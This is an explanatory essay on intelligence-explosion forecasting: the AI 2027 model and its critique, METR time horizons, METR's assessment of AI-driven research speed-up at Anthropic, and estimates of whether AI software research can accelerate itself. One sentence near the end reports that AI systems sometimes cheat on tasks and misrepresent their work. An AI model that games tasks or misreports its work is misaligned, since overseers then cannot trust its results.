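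These forecasts are old, and none of the three forecasters seems to have published new odds, though their later work considers nearer dates. Trammell and Korinek cite a 2025 model by Erdil, Besiroglu and others in which AI could automate nearly all research within several years, with rapid economic growth to follow. Davidson's later papers are about AI that automates AI research. The most outdated part of the 2021 estimate is the chance that advanced AI arrives at all. By September 2025, the median forecast on the prediction platform Metaculus was that AI would match people at every intellectual task by 2033. Raising Davidson's figure for the arrival of advanced AI from 30 to 90 percent, and leaving the second figure at a third, would triple the cautious estimate from 10 to 30 percent.

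### Output so far

AI has had little measurable effect on output. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that data centre construction had raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent by November 2026, or 0.6 percent when combined with the accompanying stock market boom. The effect is small because most of the equipment is imported. These are one-time increases in the level of output, and they come from spending on AI, not from work that AI does. Furman sees signs that AI is also making the economy more productive, but calls them "debatable and not large".

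Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), four economists at the Federal Reserve, also find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI has had a small effect on productivity so far, with most firms using it lightly or not at all. American output per hour grew by about 2.5 percent in the year to early 2026, but CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a measure that removes the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder, which rose by just 0.07 percent. Feng (2026) reports in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* that Furman expects AI to help raise productivity growth from 1.5 to about 2.5 percent a year, not to the 10 percent that some people in Silicon Valley imagine.

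These figures are evidence against an explosion that starts with the automation of production. If machines were building more machines, early signs would appear in investment, capital's share of income and growth. Nordhaus's tests, since extended to 2025, still show no such signs.

GDP figures are much less informative about an explosion that starts with research. AI could transform a few laboratories while the rest of the economy looked normal, and Trammell and Korinek note that this version of the theory predicts little advance warning in economic data. Evidence for or against it would have to come from the speed of AI research.

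## The AI 2027 forecast and its ever-shorter doubling times

Some forecasters estimate the speed of AI progress from tests of what finished AI systems can do. The best-known forecast of this kind is the timeline model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published both in April 2025. The model gave almost even odds to a curve that reaches infinity within four years. The infinity came from an assumption that each doubling in the length of task an AI can do is easier than the one before, not from a feedback loop, which was a separate part of the model.

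### Adding up the doublings

METR finds an AI's time horizon by timing skilled people on a set of software tasks and working out the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of early 2025, at around 50 minutes. It also found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

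Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, used the stricter standard of 80 percent success, for which the best horizon was then 15 minutes. They forecast when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. Lifland thought this would require a horizon of about 10 years of human working time, and Jurkovic about 1.5 months. Both expected the first doubling to take 4.5 months.

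Lifland and Jurkovic were less sure about the later doublings. Lifland gave a 45 percent chance that the doubling time would stay the same, a 45 percent chance that each doubling would take 10 percent less time than the last, and a 10 percent chance that each would take 10 percent more. Jurkovic gave the same three outcomes chances of 50, 40 and 10 percent.

Suppose, to keep the numbers round, that the first doubling takes 6 months. If each one takes 10 percent less time than the last, the second takes 5.4 months and the third 4.86. The total for all of them is

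6 + 5.4 + 4.86 + … = 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 months

so infinitely many doublings fit into five years.

| Doublings | Months elapsed | Horizon in working time, starting from 15 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 24.6 | 8 hours |
| 10 | 39.1 | 6 weeks |
| 20 | 52.7 | 131 years |
| 30 | 57.5 | 134,000 years |
| No limit | 60 | infinite |

This is the basic equation again, with ε at about 0.15. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as in the forecast, the curve reaches infinity after 45 months, around the end of 2028. It passes Lifland's 10-year threshold after about 37 months, compared with 73 months if the doubling time stays constant.

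The full model then added a few months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, and shortened the timeline to account for AI speeding up the research. That speed-up applied to all three curves, so even the one labelled exponential grew faster than an exponential. With Lifland's numbers, the median date for a superhuman coder was August 2027. Lifland put more weight on a second model, which added hurdles after the early tests and had a median of December 2028.

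### The starting point and the fit to the past

In June 2025, a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model. One complaint was that the curve reaches infinity at a finite date whatever numbers go into it. The time until that date is the first doubling time divided by the percentage by which each doubling time is shorter than the last. After that date, the formula gives numbers with an imaginary part.

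The starting horizon does not appear in this calculation. An AI that starts with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that starts with 15 minutes. In the 6-month example, the first AI's horizon would take 58.6 months to grow to 15 minutes, then become infinite about six weeks later.

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, written in December 2025, answers that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. If doublings get easier as AI improves, a much weaker AI should take much longer to complete its first one. In the same example, the AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need almost 22 years for its first doubling, and its horizon would take about 217 years to reach infinity.

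This answer removes the absurdity, but the date still depends entirely on two numbers, neither of which is known well. The table shows how many months pass before the horizon becomes infinite.

| Each doubling is shorter by | First doubling takes 3.5 months | 4.5 months | 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | 23 | 30 | 47 |
| 10% | 35 | 45 | 70 |
| 5% | 70 | 90 | 140 |
| 2% | 175 | 225 | 350 |

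The April 2025 forecast gave a range for the first doubling time but made each later doubling time exactly 10 percent shorter than the one before. Lifland added a range for that percentage in May.

titotal also ran the model backward to see whether it matched the past, and it did so poorly. Part of the trouble was the multiplier for how much AI speeds up research, which was supposed to rise from about 1.1 in 2025 to 8.5 when superhuman coders arrived. Continued back to 2022, it fell to about 0.6, as if early AI tools had made research slower than having none.

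The AI Futures Project blamed a bug. The code scaled up the whole multiplier, giving 3.06 at the halfway point, when it should have scaled up only the part above 1, giving 1.87. Fixing this delayed the median date by about nine months. It also made the accelerating curve match past horizons much better and the constant one worse, which the group attributed to luck, since nobody had run the model backward before publishing it. Together, this fix, corrections from another critic and a few of the group's own moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55 to 30 percent.

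Even a good fit to past data would not have settled much about the future. titotal fitted two different accelerating curves to METR's data about equally well. By 2030, one gave an infinite horizon and the other gave a horizon of a few months. The AI Futures Project agrees that many curves fit, and says its case for acceleration rests mainly on conceptual arguments.

### Why each doubling might be easier

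Those arguments were thin in April 2025. Lifland and Jurkovic pointed out that the doubling time had been about 3.5 months in 2024–2025, half the average since 2019, but acknowledged that this came from only a few data points. They also suggested that, for people, the step from one-month to two-month tasks is smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. On their curve, AI makes the first of these steps in 37 percent less time than the second. titotal doubted that the human pattern carries over to AI, because AI learns from examples and there are far more worked examples of short tasks than of long ones.

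The reply concedes that the original reasoning was underdeveloped and gives two better arguments. The first is that a task's length is defined as the time it takes people, so an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition. If such an AI is ever built, the horizon has to reach infinity by that date, which exponential growth can't do. METR's researchers had made the same argument when they introduced the measure.

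The logic is sound if the AI succeeds often enough at every task length. The AI Futures Project thinks it less likely that the AI's success rate would slip below 80 percent on extremely long tasks, which would make its horizon enormous but finite. But the argument does not establish when the horizon would become infinite or how it would grow before then. The horizon could double at a constant rate for decades and then shoot up in the last few months. The group accepts that this is conceivable but expects the acceleration to show earlier. A physicist who commented on the group's blog objected that such trends are "unphysical" and that an exponential is usually the right choice.

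The second argument is that long projects depend on the general skills of making plans, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes, which are much the same whether a project takes one year or two. Short tasks depend more on specialised knowledge, which an AI has to pick up piece by piece. Progress should therefore become more sudden once the limit is general skills.

Lifland tested the curve against this intuition by estimating how hard various steps would be, without checking what the estimates implied. By his estimates, each doubling was about 7 percent easier than the last between hours and weeks, and about 30 percent easier between weeks and years. Those figures imply a curve that bends little at first and sharply later. The group kept the constant percentage because it found no better function that was equally simple.

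Fithian's (2026) *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* provides some evidence on how difficulty rises with task length, based on the results of 26 AI systems on 228 METR tasks. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises by roughly the same amount with each doubling of task length, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This counts somewhat against the AI 2027 curve, because doublings do not keep getting easier over the range that METR has tested. The results don't show whether the same is true of tasks that take weeks or months, where Lifland expects most of the acceleration.

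It could also explain part of the speed-up in 2024. The leading models must have passed through the easy stretch before their horizons reached 50 minutes in early 2025, so horizons may have grown faster for a while even if the models were improving steadily.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project published a successor, the *AI Futures Model*, at the end of December 2025. One of its reasons for modelling is that surveys are a poor substitute. In a 2023 survey, AI academics gave a median date for human-level AI of either 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition.

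The new model keeps the shrinking doublings but measures them in effective compute, which combines computing power with software efficiency, rather than in time. In the central case, each doubling of the horizon needs 8 percent fewer orders of magnitude of effective compute than the last. The infinite series of doublings therefore needs only 12.5 times as many orders of magnitude as the first doubling. If the first doubling needed a threefold increase in effective compute, for example, the horizon would become infinite after an increase of about 900,000-fold.

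That number is large but finite, so in this model the time horizon can become infinite while the computing power and software behind it remain finite. The date depends on how fast effective compute grows, which depends on how much AI speeds up research. Lifland now thinks the 45 percent weight on acceleration was too low, even though the new model's dates are later overall.

### What an infinite horizon would mean

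An infinite horizon need not mean infinite ability. Ord compares the horizon to the mean time between failures, a measure engineers use for ordinary machines. A system that gets through 99 percent of its working hours without a mistake fails about once every 100 hours. At 99.9 percent it fails once every 1,000 hours, and at 99.99 percent once every 10,000. At 100 percent it never fails, so the mean time between failures is infinite, even though the success rate has risen by only one percentage point and shows no singularity when plotted.

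A METR horizon works in a similar way. If it became infinite, the AI could reliably do the kinds of task in the test, however long. Ord notes that the AI might still be worse than people at learning on the job or having original ideas, and that another AI might do the same tasks with much less computing power or solve far harder ones. The AI Futures Project defends its curve with almost the same point, that an infinite horizon only requires an AI to do everything people can do, not everything that could be done.

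Calling the curve's infinity impossible is therefore not a good objection, but for the same reason, the infinity is not evidence of a technological singularity. The growth models require research to speed up without limit, and an AI that can stay on one task for a thousand years does not necessarily finish any task sooner.

### The record to late 2026

The first results after the forecast came too early to distinguish an accelerating curve from one with a constant doubling time. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 had an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes, up from 20 for the previous best. A commenter called this strong evidence against AI 2027, because a graph published with the scenario showed 4 hours by the end of the year. But Lifland had told titotal that the graph was only a rough illustration. With the model's central numbers, and leaving out any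 speed-up from AI research, the accelerating curve gives about 65 minutes at the end of 2025 and the constant one gives 60.

Measuring the models then became difficult because they were outgrowing the tests. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, of which 31 take people eight hours or more. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50 percent horizon of 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The longest tasks took people 16 hours, and according to Ord, METR warned against using that version of the set to estimate longer horizons.

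METR added longer tasks in its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months. The same models still do worse than people on open-ended work that calls for judgement. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with only a one-in-five chance of more than 40.

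A time horizon of one working week at 50 percent success probably corresponds to about 8 hours at 80 percent success, if the roughly fivefold gap between the two measures in 2025 still holds. For November 2026, the model's central numbers give 5.4 hours with a constant doubling time and 12 hours with a shrinking one. That estimate falls between them, and the uncertainty easily covers both.

The doubling time itself slightly favours the constant curve. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, put it at about 3.5 months for models released since 2024 and described a possible return to seven months by the end of 2026. Neither that slowdown nor a clear acceleration has appeared. If each doubling had taken 10 percent less time than the last, starting from 4.5 months in March 2025, the current one would take about 2.5 months. However, the reported 3.6 months may be an average over several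 years, which would be slow to show a recent change.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Better evidence of a recent change comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. A small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal test results, computing budgets, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

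The team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of it to help from AI. This is the feedback that the growth models assume.

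The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how one analyses the tests, and 1.4 times if one includes models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that this doubled pace is several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario and that, on a naive extrapolation, fully self-improving AI may be less than a year away. But even if the growth rate of AI capability has doubled over the past year, a single doubling is compatible with very different futures.

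| What the growth rate does next | Time until it doubles again | Singularity? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stays at the new level | Never | No |
| Rises by the same amount every year | 2 years | No |
| Doubles every year | 1 year | No |
| Doubles in half the time it took before, again and again | 6 months | Yes, after 1 year |

All four paths have the same past. On the first, AI has moved to a faster exponential. The second and third are superexponential but remain finite at every date, and only the fourth reaches a singularity.

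METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which makes the first path less likely in the short run. A second assessment in 2027 could help distinguish between the other paths, but not if its range were again as wide as 1.1 to 2.9. Even several quick doublings in a row would not prove that growth was following the last path, because the growth rate could still level off later. Ord considers a lasting move to a faster exponential quite plausible, since each round of improvement probably takes some minimum amount of time.

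## Whether AI software research can speed itself up on fixed hardware

METR's assessment of Anthropic measured the pace of progress while the company was also adding chips, so it does not show whether progress would keep accelerating through better software alone. A new chip factory takes years to build, but a company can start using a better algorithm almost at once. If AI can speed itself up on existing hardware, slow factory construction would not limit the pace.

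Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out the case for a software intelligence explosion in a March 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought. They use "software" to mean everything that improves AI apart from the chips, such as network designs, training methods, data and the tools around a finished model. They start from the point when AI can replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company, and ask whether progress would then speed up or die away if the hardware stayed constant.

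### More researchers and harder discoveries

On that day the research workforce would grow enormously, because training a leading AI system takes far more computing power than running it. A company that had just trained one in 2025 could have used the same chips to run hundreds of thousands of copies. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate a much larger workforce of 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. They divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) that OpenAI can generate in a day by the roughly half a million that AI models used on runs of up to eight hours in one set of research tasks.

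This assumes that an AI as good as an expert needs no more computing power to run than today's systems. Eth and Davidson point out that such an AI might at first need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thinking. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

A larger workforce speeds up progress but doesn't necessarily keep it accelerating. In Eth and Davidson's toy model, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. The next doubling takes more papers because the easy ideas are gone.

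| Outcome | Papers needed for each doubling | Months each doubling takes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Progress fizzles | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| Progress explodes | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

When each doubling needs 50 percent more papers than the last, it takes three-quarters as long, so if the first takes 2 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 2 / (1 − 0.75) = 8 months. Ideas get harder to find both in the case that explodes and in the case that fizzles. Progress accelerates if each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the one before, which means that r is above 1. In the case that explodes, r is about 1.7, and in the case that fizzles, it is about 0.6.

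### Estimating r from the past

Nobody has to wait for automated research to estimate r, because human researchers have been improving AI software for years. In the idea production function, technology grows at the rate δ L^λ A^(−β). If that rate has been steady, L^λ must have grown as fast as A^β, so λ times the growth rate of research effort equals β times the growth rate of technology. Dividing gives

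r = λ/β = (growth rate of software efficiency) / (growth rate of research effort)

The parameter r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort. Researchers usually measure efficiency by how little computing power a program needs to reach a fixed score, and effort by the number of people publishing in the field.

The table includes the estimates Eth and Davidson used, most of which came from the research group Epoch AI, and later estimates by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and the economist Parker Whitfill. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists several of these estimates side by side.

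| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | – |
| Image recognition (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.1 |
| Image recognition (earlier estimate) | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | – |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | – |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | – |

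Most central estimates are above 1, but language models are the only case where the whole range is above 1. Ho and Whitfill's own range for reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error, is 0.4 to 2.7. The last row is a very rough estimate that compares a typical improvement in algorithms of 28 percent a year with growth of about 7 percent a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

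Eth and Davidson then adjust these figures for things the data leave out. Better fine-tuning, tools and thinking speed multiply the gains from better training, and counting them might double r. Counting new abilities, as well as reductions in the computing power needed for old ones, might double it again. That gives a range of about 1 to 4. But all the data come from years when computing power was growing fast, and a fixed stock of chips would allow fewer experiments, so Eth and Davidson lower the range to between 0.5 and 2. These figures make a software intelligence explosion quite possible, but the threshold for one is in the middle of the range.

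### Simulating the explosion

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, August 2025), Davidson and Houlden estimated how large the effect might be. They simulated software progress many times, drawing the main quantities at random from ranges they considered plausible.

Davidson and Houlden first estimate how much AI software progress would speed up on the day AI takes over the research. They assume that 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, replace each human researcher, so research labour rises 900-fold. Progress speeds up much less than that because the AI systems must share the same chips for experiments. Five AI researchers surveyed put the gain in overall progress at between 2 and 20 times. If software accounts for half of all progress, their average answer of 5 implies a tenfold gain in software. Other methods gave estimates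 of 15, 21 and 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a cautious range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8.

They also need a value for r, and reach it by a chain of adjustments to the older estimate for image recognition.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning and tools add further gains | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
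| No new scale of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
| Progress before 2030 uses up easy ideas | 1.2 |

The final range is 0.4 to 3.6, with a 60 percent chance that progress accelerates. Each step is a guess with some evidence behind it, and the result is sensitive to each one. For example, the doubling in the second row is a compromise between estimates of 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. Using the machine-learning estimate alone would make the last row almost exactly 1.

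Finally, the simulation sets a ceiling on how far software can improve. A person needs about 10^24 calculations to learn what an adult knows, and Davidson and Houlden suppose that the first fully automated AI researcher will need 10^28, so AI could improve ten-thousandfold before it learns as efficiently as people do. They add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude because human learning is far from perfect: people don't live long enough to read very much, and they spend little of their time on relevant study. They put the total at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates. As software approaches the ceiling, r falls steadily to zero, so the simulation never reaches a singularity.

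| Progress at recent rates | Chance it fits into one year | Chance it fits into four months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Three years of AI progress is roughly the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. Fitting thirty years of progress into one year would require what Davidson and Houlden call a major paradigm shift. They have little confidence in the exact numbers.

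The one-year figures depend much less on feedback than they seem to. If software kept its new speed for a year without accelerating further, three years of progress would require an initial gain of at least 6, and ten years would require at least 20. About 60 percent of the assumed range meets the first threshold and 17 percent meets the second, which is nearly the same as the simulation's odds. Feedback makes more difference in the four-month column, where a constant speed would give odds of about 21 percent for three years of progress and zero for ten. In roughly one run in eight, feedback therefore produces a result that the initial gain could not have produced alone.

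With the median values, the feedback has very little effect. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the ceiling, and by then the feedback has added at most about a third to the initial eightfold gain.

### Ten times faster in 17 months

Chan and colleagues are more optimistic about acceleration in their Cambridge working paper, published in September 2026. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. Eth and Davidson are also authors, so the paper is not an independent check on the Forethought reports.

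Its calculation averages Ho and Whitfill's estimates for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. In the basic equation, ε is then 0.39, so each doubling of software takes 76 percent as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the doubling time for training efficiency, progress is ten times faster than today after about 17 months.

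If extended, the same series of doublings becomes infinite after 19 months. Chan and colleagues treat this as the point where the model breaks down, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware can operate only so fast. They also expect r to fall below 1 eventually. This interpretation is reasonable, but it doesn't establish when the breakdown starts, and a forecast for month 17 relies on the equation until two months before it becomes infinite.

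Li and colleagues used the same values to test how much luck could change the date. If progress comes in many improvements of 1 percent each, the model almost always reaches infinity in 15 to 18 months. If every improvement doubles the quality of the software, it could easily take anywhere from 10 to 32 months. They use these dates to illustrate the mathematics and warn against treating them as forecasts.

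The value of λ is also somewhat doubtful. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6, which would mean that people working at the same time help each other far more than they duplicate each other's work. Most models in this debate assume that λ is at most 1, and Davidson and Houlden use 0.6. With the same r, setting λ to 0.6 lowers ε to 0.17, and progress takes about 37 months to become ten times faster. Chan and colleagues leave shortages of computing power and data out of this calculation, and either would slow the acceleration further or stop it.

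### Weak data and an untested equation

Ho and Whitfill, who produced the estimates behind this calculation, argued in November 2025 that the data were poor and the equation might be wrong.

They measured research effort by counting the papers in each field, but ideas cross between fields. For example, language models depend on residual connections, a way of linking a network's layers that owes a lot to work on image recognition, which a count of language papers leaves out. They also had only an average growth rate for progress, so they had to assume that software had improved at a constant pace.

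They also tried a different measure of effort, based on OpenAI's staff and spending on computing. From 2022 to 2025, staff grew at 0.85 a year (in natural logarithms, or about 2.3-fold) and computing at 1.3. With computing counted as two-thirds of the total, effort grew at 1.15, while the efficiency of training grew at 1.1. Dividing the growth in efficiency by the growth in effort gives an r of 0.96. This measure leaves out academic research, which probably grew more slowly, so the true value may be higher.

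Other errors also bias estimates of r in known directions. Chan and colleagues note that some apparent software progress may come from bigger computers. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains when there is a lot of computing power and small ones when there is little. Estimates from a period when computing power was growing would therefore overstate r for a fixed stock of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, and including them would raise r.

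The equation comes from economies where research and technology grow by a few percent a year. A software intelligence explosion would multiply the number of researchers by thousands within a few years. Nobody has observed anything similar, and the equation has no limit on how many researchers can work at once.

Ho and Whitfill's most damaging point is that a fixed supply of chips limits the speedup from better AI. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of research effort and stops growing, only the remaining third can respond to better AI, so r falls to a third of its measured value. This lowers their central estimates from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6, and progress slows in all three fields.

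Davidson and Houlden made the same kind of correction, but only from 4 to 3. Cutting r to a third at that step would have given them a final value of about 0.5 instead of 1.2. The two sides use nearly the same data and the same equation, and disagree only about how much progress depends on computing power for experiments.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

Even cutting r to a third may overstate the case for an explosion. That cut assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between labour and computing power, so that more labour always helps, though less and less. If the elasticity is lower, a fixed number of chips caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this elasticity and worked out what an explosion would require in each case.

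| Elasticity (σ) between labour and computing power | Condition for an explosion |
| --- | --- |
| Above 1 | λ is greater than β |
| Exactly 1 | Labour's share of research effort, times λ, is greater than β |
| Below 1 | β is negative, so ideas get easier to find |

The condition in the last row is very unlikely to hold. If it did, a constant number of human researchers would be enough to start an explosion.

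Their 27 observations covered OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how each company's computing power per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing. One version of the model put σ at 2.58, which would mean that labour easily replaces computing power. The other put it at −0.10. σ can't be negative, but this estimate was not statistically different from zero, which would mean that labour hardly replaces computing power at all.

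The results differ because they use different units of computing. Suppose that the price of a calculation falls tenfold relative to wages, while the largest AI models come to need a hundred times as many calculations. An experiment on a model of nearly the largest size then becomes ten times more expensive relative to wages. Suppose also that companies respond by using much more computing power per employee. If calculations are the right unit, companies bought more of something that had become cheaper, which suggests that computing and labour can replace each other. If the right unit is an experiment at nearly full size, companies kept paying for experiments as they became more expensive, which suggests that they could not do without them.

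Neither version is obviously right. Whitfill and Wu had better data for the version with calculations. But if that version were correct, adding the size of the largest models to the analysis should not have changed the answer, and it changed it completely. They also had no figures for how much computing each company used for research, so they relied on one press report about OpenAI in 2024, which put research at a third of spending on training, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This holds the number of full-size experiments constant in the data, which could make the low estimate badly wrong.

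If the number of experiments really was constant, the pessimistic result has a problem. Progress should have slowed if experiments were essential, but the efficiency of training language models doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, and later estimates show no sign of slowing. A sceptic could answer that the experiments were getting bigger, and that bigger models made new improvements possible. That source of progress would be gone on fixed hardware.

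Eth and Davidson list several ways around a shortage of experiments. AI researchers could design them better, remove bugs before running them and stop them as soon as the answer was clear. They could work on fine-tuning and tools, which need less computing. They could also learn from small models, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

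Learning from models a thousandth of the size allows a thousand times as many experiments, but this one-time gain only raises the limit that fixed hardware places on progress. In Whitfill and Wu's model, it therefore has no effect on whether growth explodes. Smaller experiments would affect that only if AI kept getting better at drawing conclusions from ever smaller ones. A limit a thousand times higher could still allow very fast progress for a while, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed. They also mention that long training runs could delay each round of improvement.

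### More copies or better ones

The estimates so far treat a better AI as equivalent to more copies of a worse one. Tadepalli, an economist at the research centre GovAI, finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli's model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work a chip does on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks faster, but the tasks left to people limit overall progress, an example of Baumol's cost disease. If only capability improves, the same number of AI researchers has to cover more tasks. Each kind of progress has its own r, and an explosion requires both to be above 1.

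In this model, AI never takes over every task, but a singularity can still occur if the set of tasks left to people shrinks fast enough as the technology improves. This requirement is weaker than the full automation that Eth and Davidson start from, and outsiders can check it earlier.

Tadepalli estimates efficiency growth at 0.92 a year by pooling four estimates of how fast the computing power needed for a fixed result has fallen. The staff of AI companies has grown at 0.86 a year, so r is 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07, with a 95 percent range of 0.45 to 2.52. The estimate that best fits the model measures the cost of running AI and would give 1.36 on its own, but it comes from a small set of models over a short period.

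Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons as a substitute. Among the tasks in METR's tests, each doubling of the horizon puts roughly 60 percent of the remaining work within reach of AI. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and slightly less than half of that growth came from software. The resulting r is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

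These figures suggest that AI will be able to do research tasks before it is cheap enough to do them in large numbers. The capability figure is less certain, though, because its 60 percent comes from 96 tasks that people chose for a test, and real research may include many more long tasks.

When Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random from their ranges, both conditions held in 49 percent of cases. Tadepalli stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out computing power for experiments. The more useful result is that the growth of efficiency matters most. Knowing it exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty, while knowing the other five inputs would remove 24 percent. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency growth, but it occurred in 85 percent of the fastest fifth.

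### AI doing AI research

AI already does a good deal of this work. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that the share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026. By May, AI was also writing more than 80 percent of the company's approved code. Li and colleagues report that by mid-August, agents at OpenAI were running for 3.1 workdays per human workday.

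These numbers measure how much work AI does, but r depends on how much the software improves as a result, so none of them is an estimate of r. OpenAI itself noted that computing power had grown at the same time and that people still had to steer the work. If a day of an agent's time were worth a day of a researcher's, the labour going into research would have roughly quadrupled. With Davidson and Houlden's values, that would make software progress only about 1.5 times faster, and an agent's day may well be worth less than a researcher's.

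Anthropic's figure allows a rough test of Tadepalli's capability condition. The human share fell from 99 to 74 percent in five months, about twice as fast as the condition requires. But bigger training runs must have contributed to the fall. If software caused slightly less than half of it, as Tadepalli assumes for time horizons, the fall is only about as fast as required. Five months at one company is very little data, but it makes the capability condition look less securely met than an r of 3.45 does.

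More direct evidence of research ability is mixed. Chan and colleagues mention AI systems that found better solutions than people to a problem in AI safety research. They describe an automated pipeline that came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, where standards can be laxer than at the main conference. But AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks, misrepresent their work or fail completely. GPT-6, for example, fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Systems that score well on benchmarks also do not always make real work more productive.

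These weaknesses are good evidence that research is not yet fully automated, but they reveal little about what would happen once it is. An AI that still needs people to step in cannot run the loop alone, and r could be above or below 1 once a better AI does. Chan and colleagues think AI's contribution is still too small to sustain acceleration without more people or chips, but that newer systems are probably getting close to that point.

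### An experiment that would measure r

More analysis of old data is unlikely to settle the question, since labour, computing power and software all grew together. Ho and Whitfill therefore suggested experiments that randomly assign computing budgets to researchers and compare how much each group improves the software. They also called for tests of whether methods that work on small models still work on large ones.

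To measure r, a laboratory could fix the number of chips and have an AI improve a training method, using the same version throughout so that each day represents the same amount of work. It would then count the days of AI work needed for each doubling of efficiency. If every doubling took less than twice as much work as the one before, r would be above 1. The laboratory could find λ, which measures how much parallel work helps, by running some groups with ten times as many agents. It could run others with more chips to test how far labour can replace computing power.

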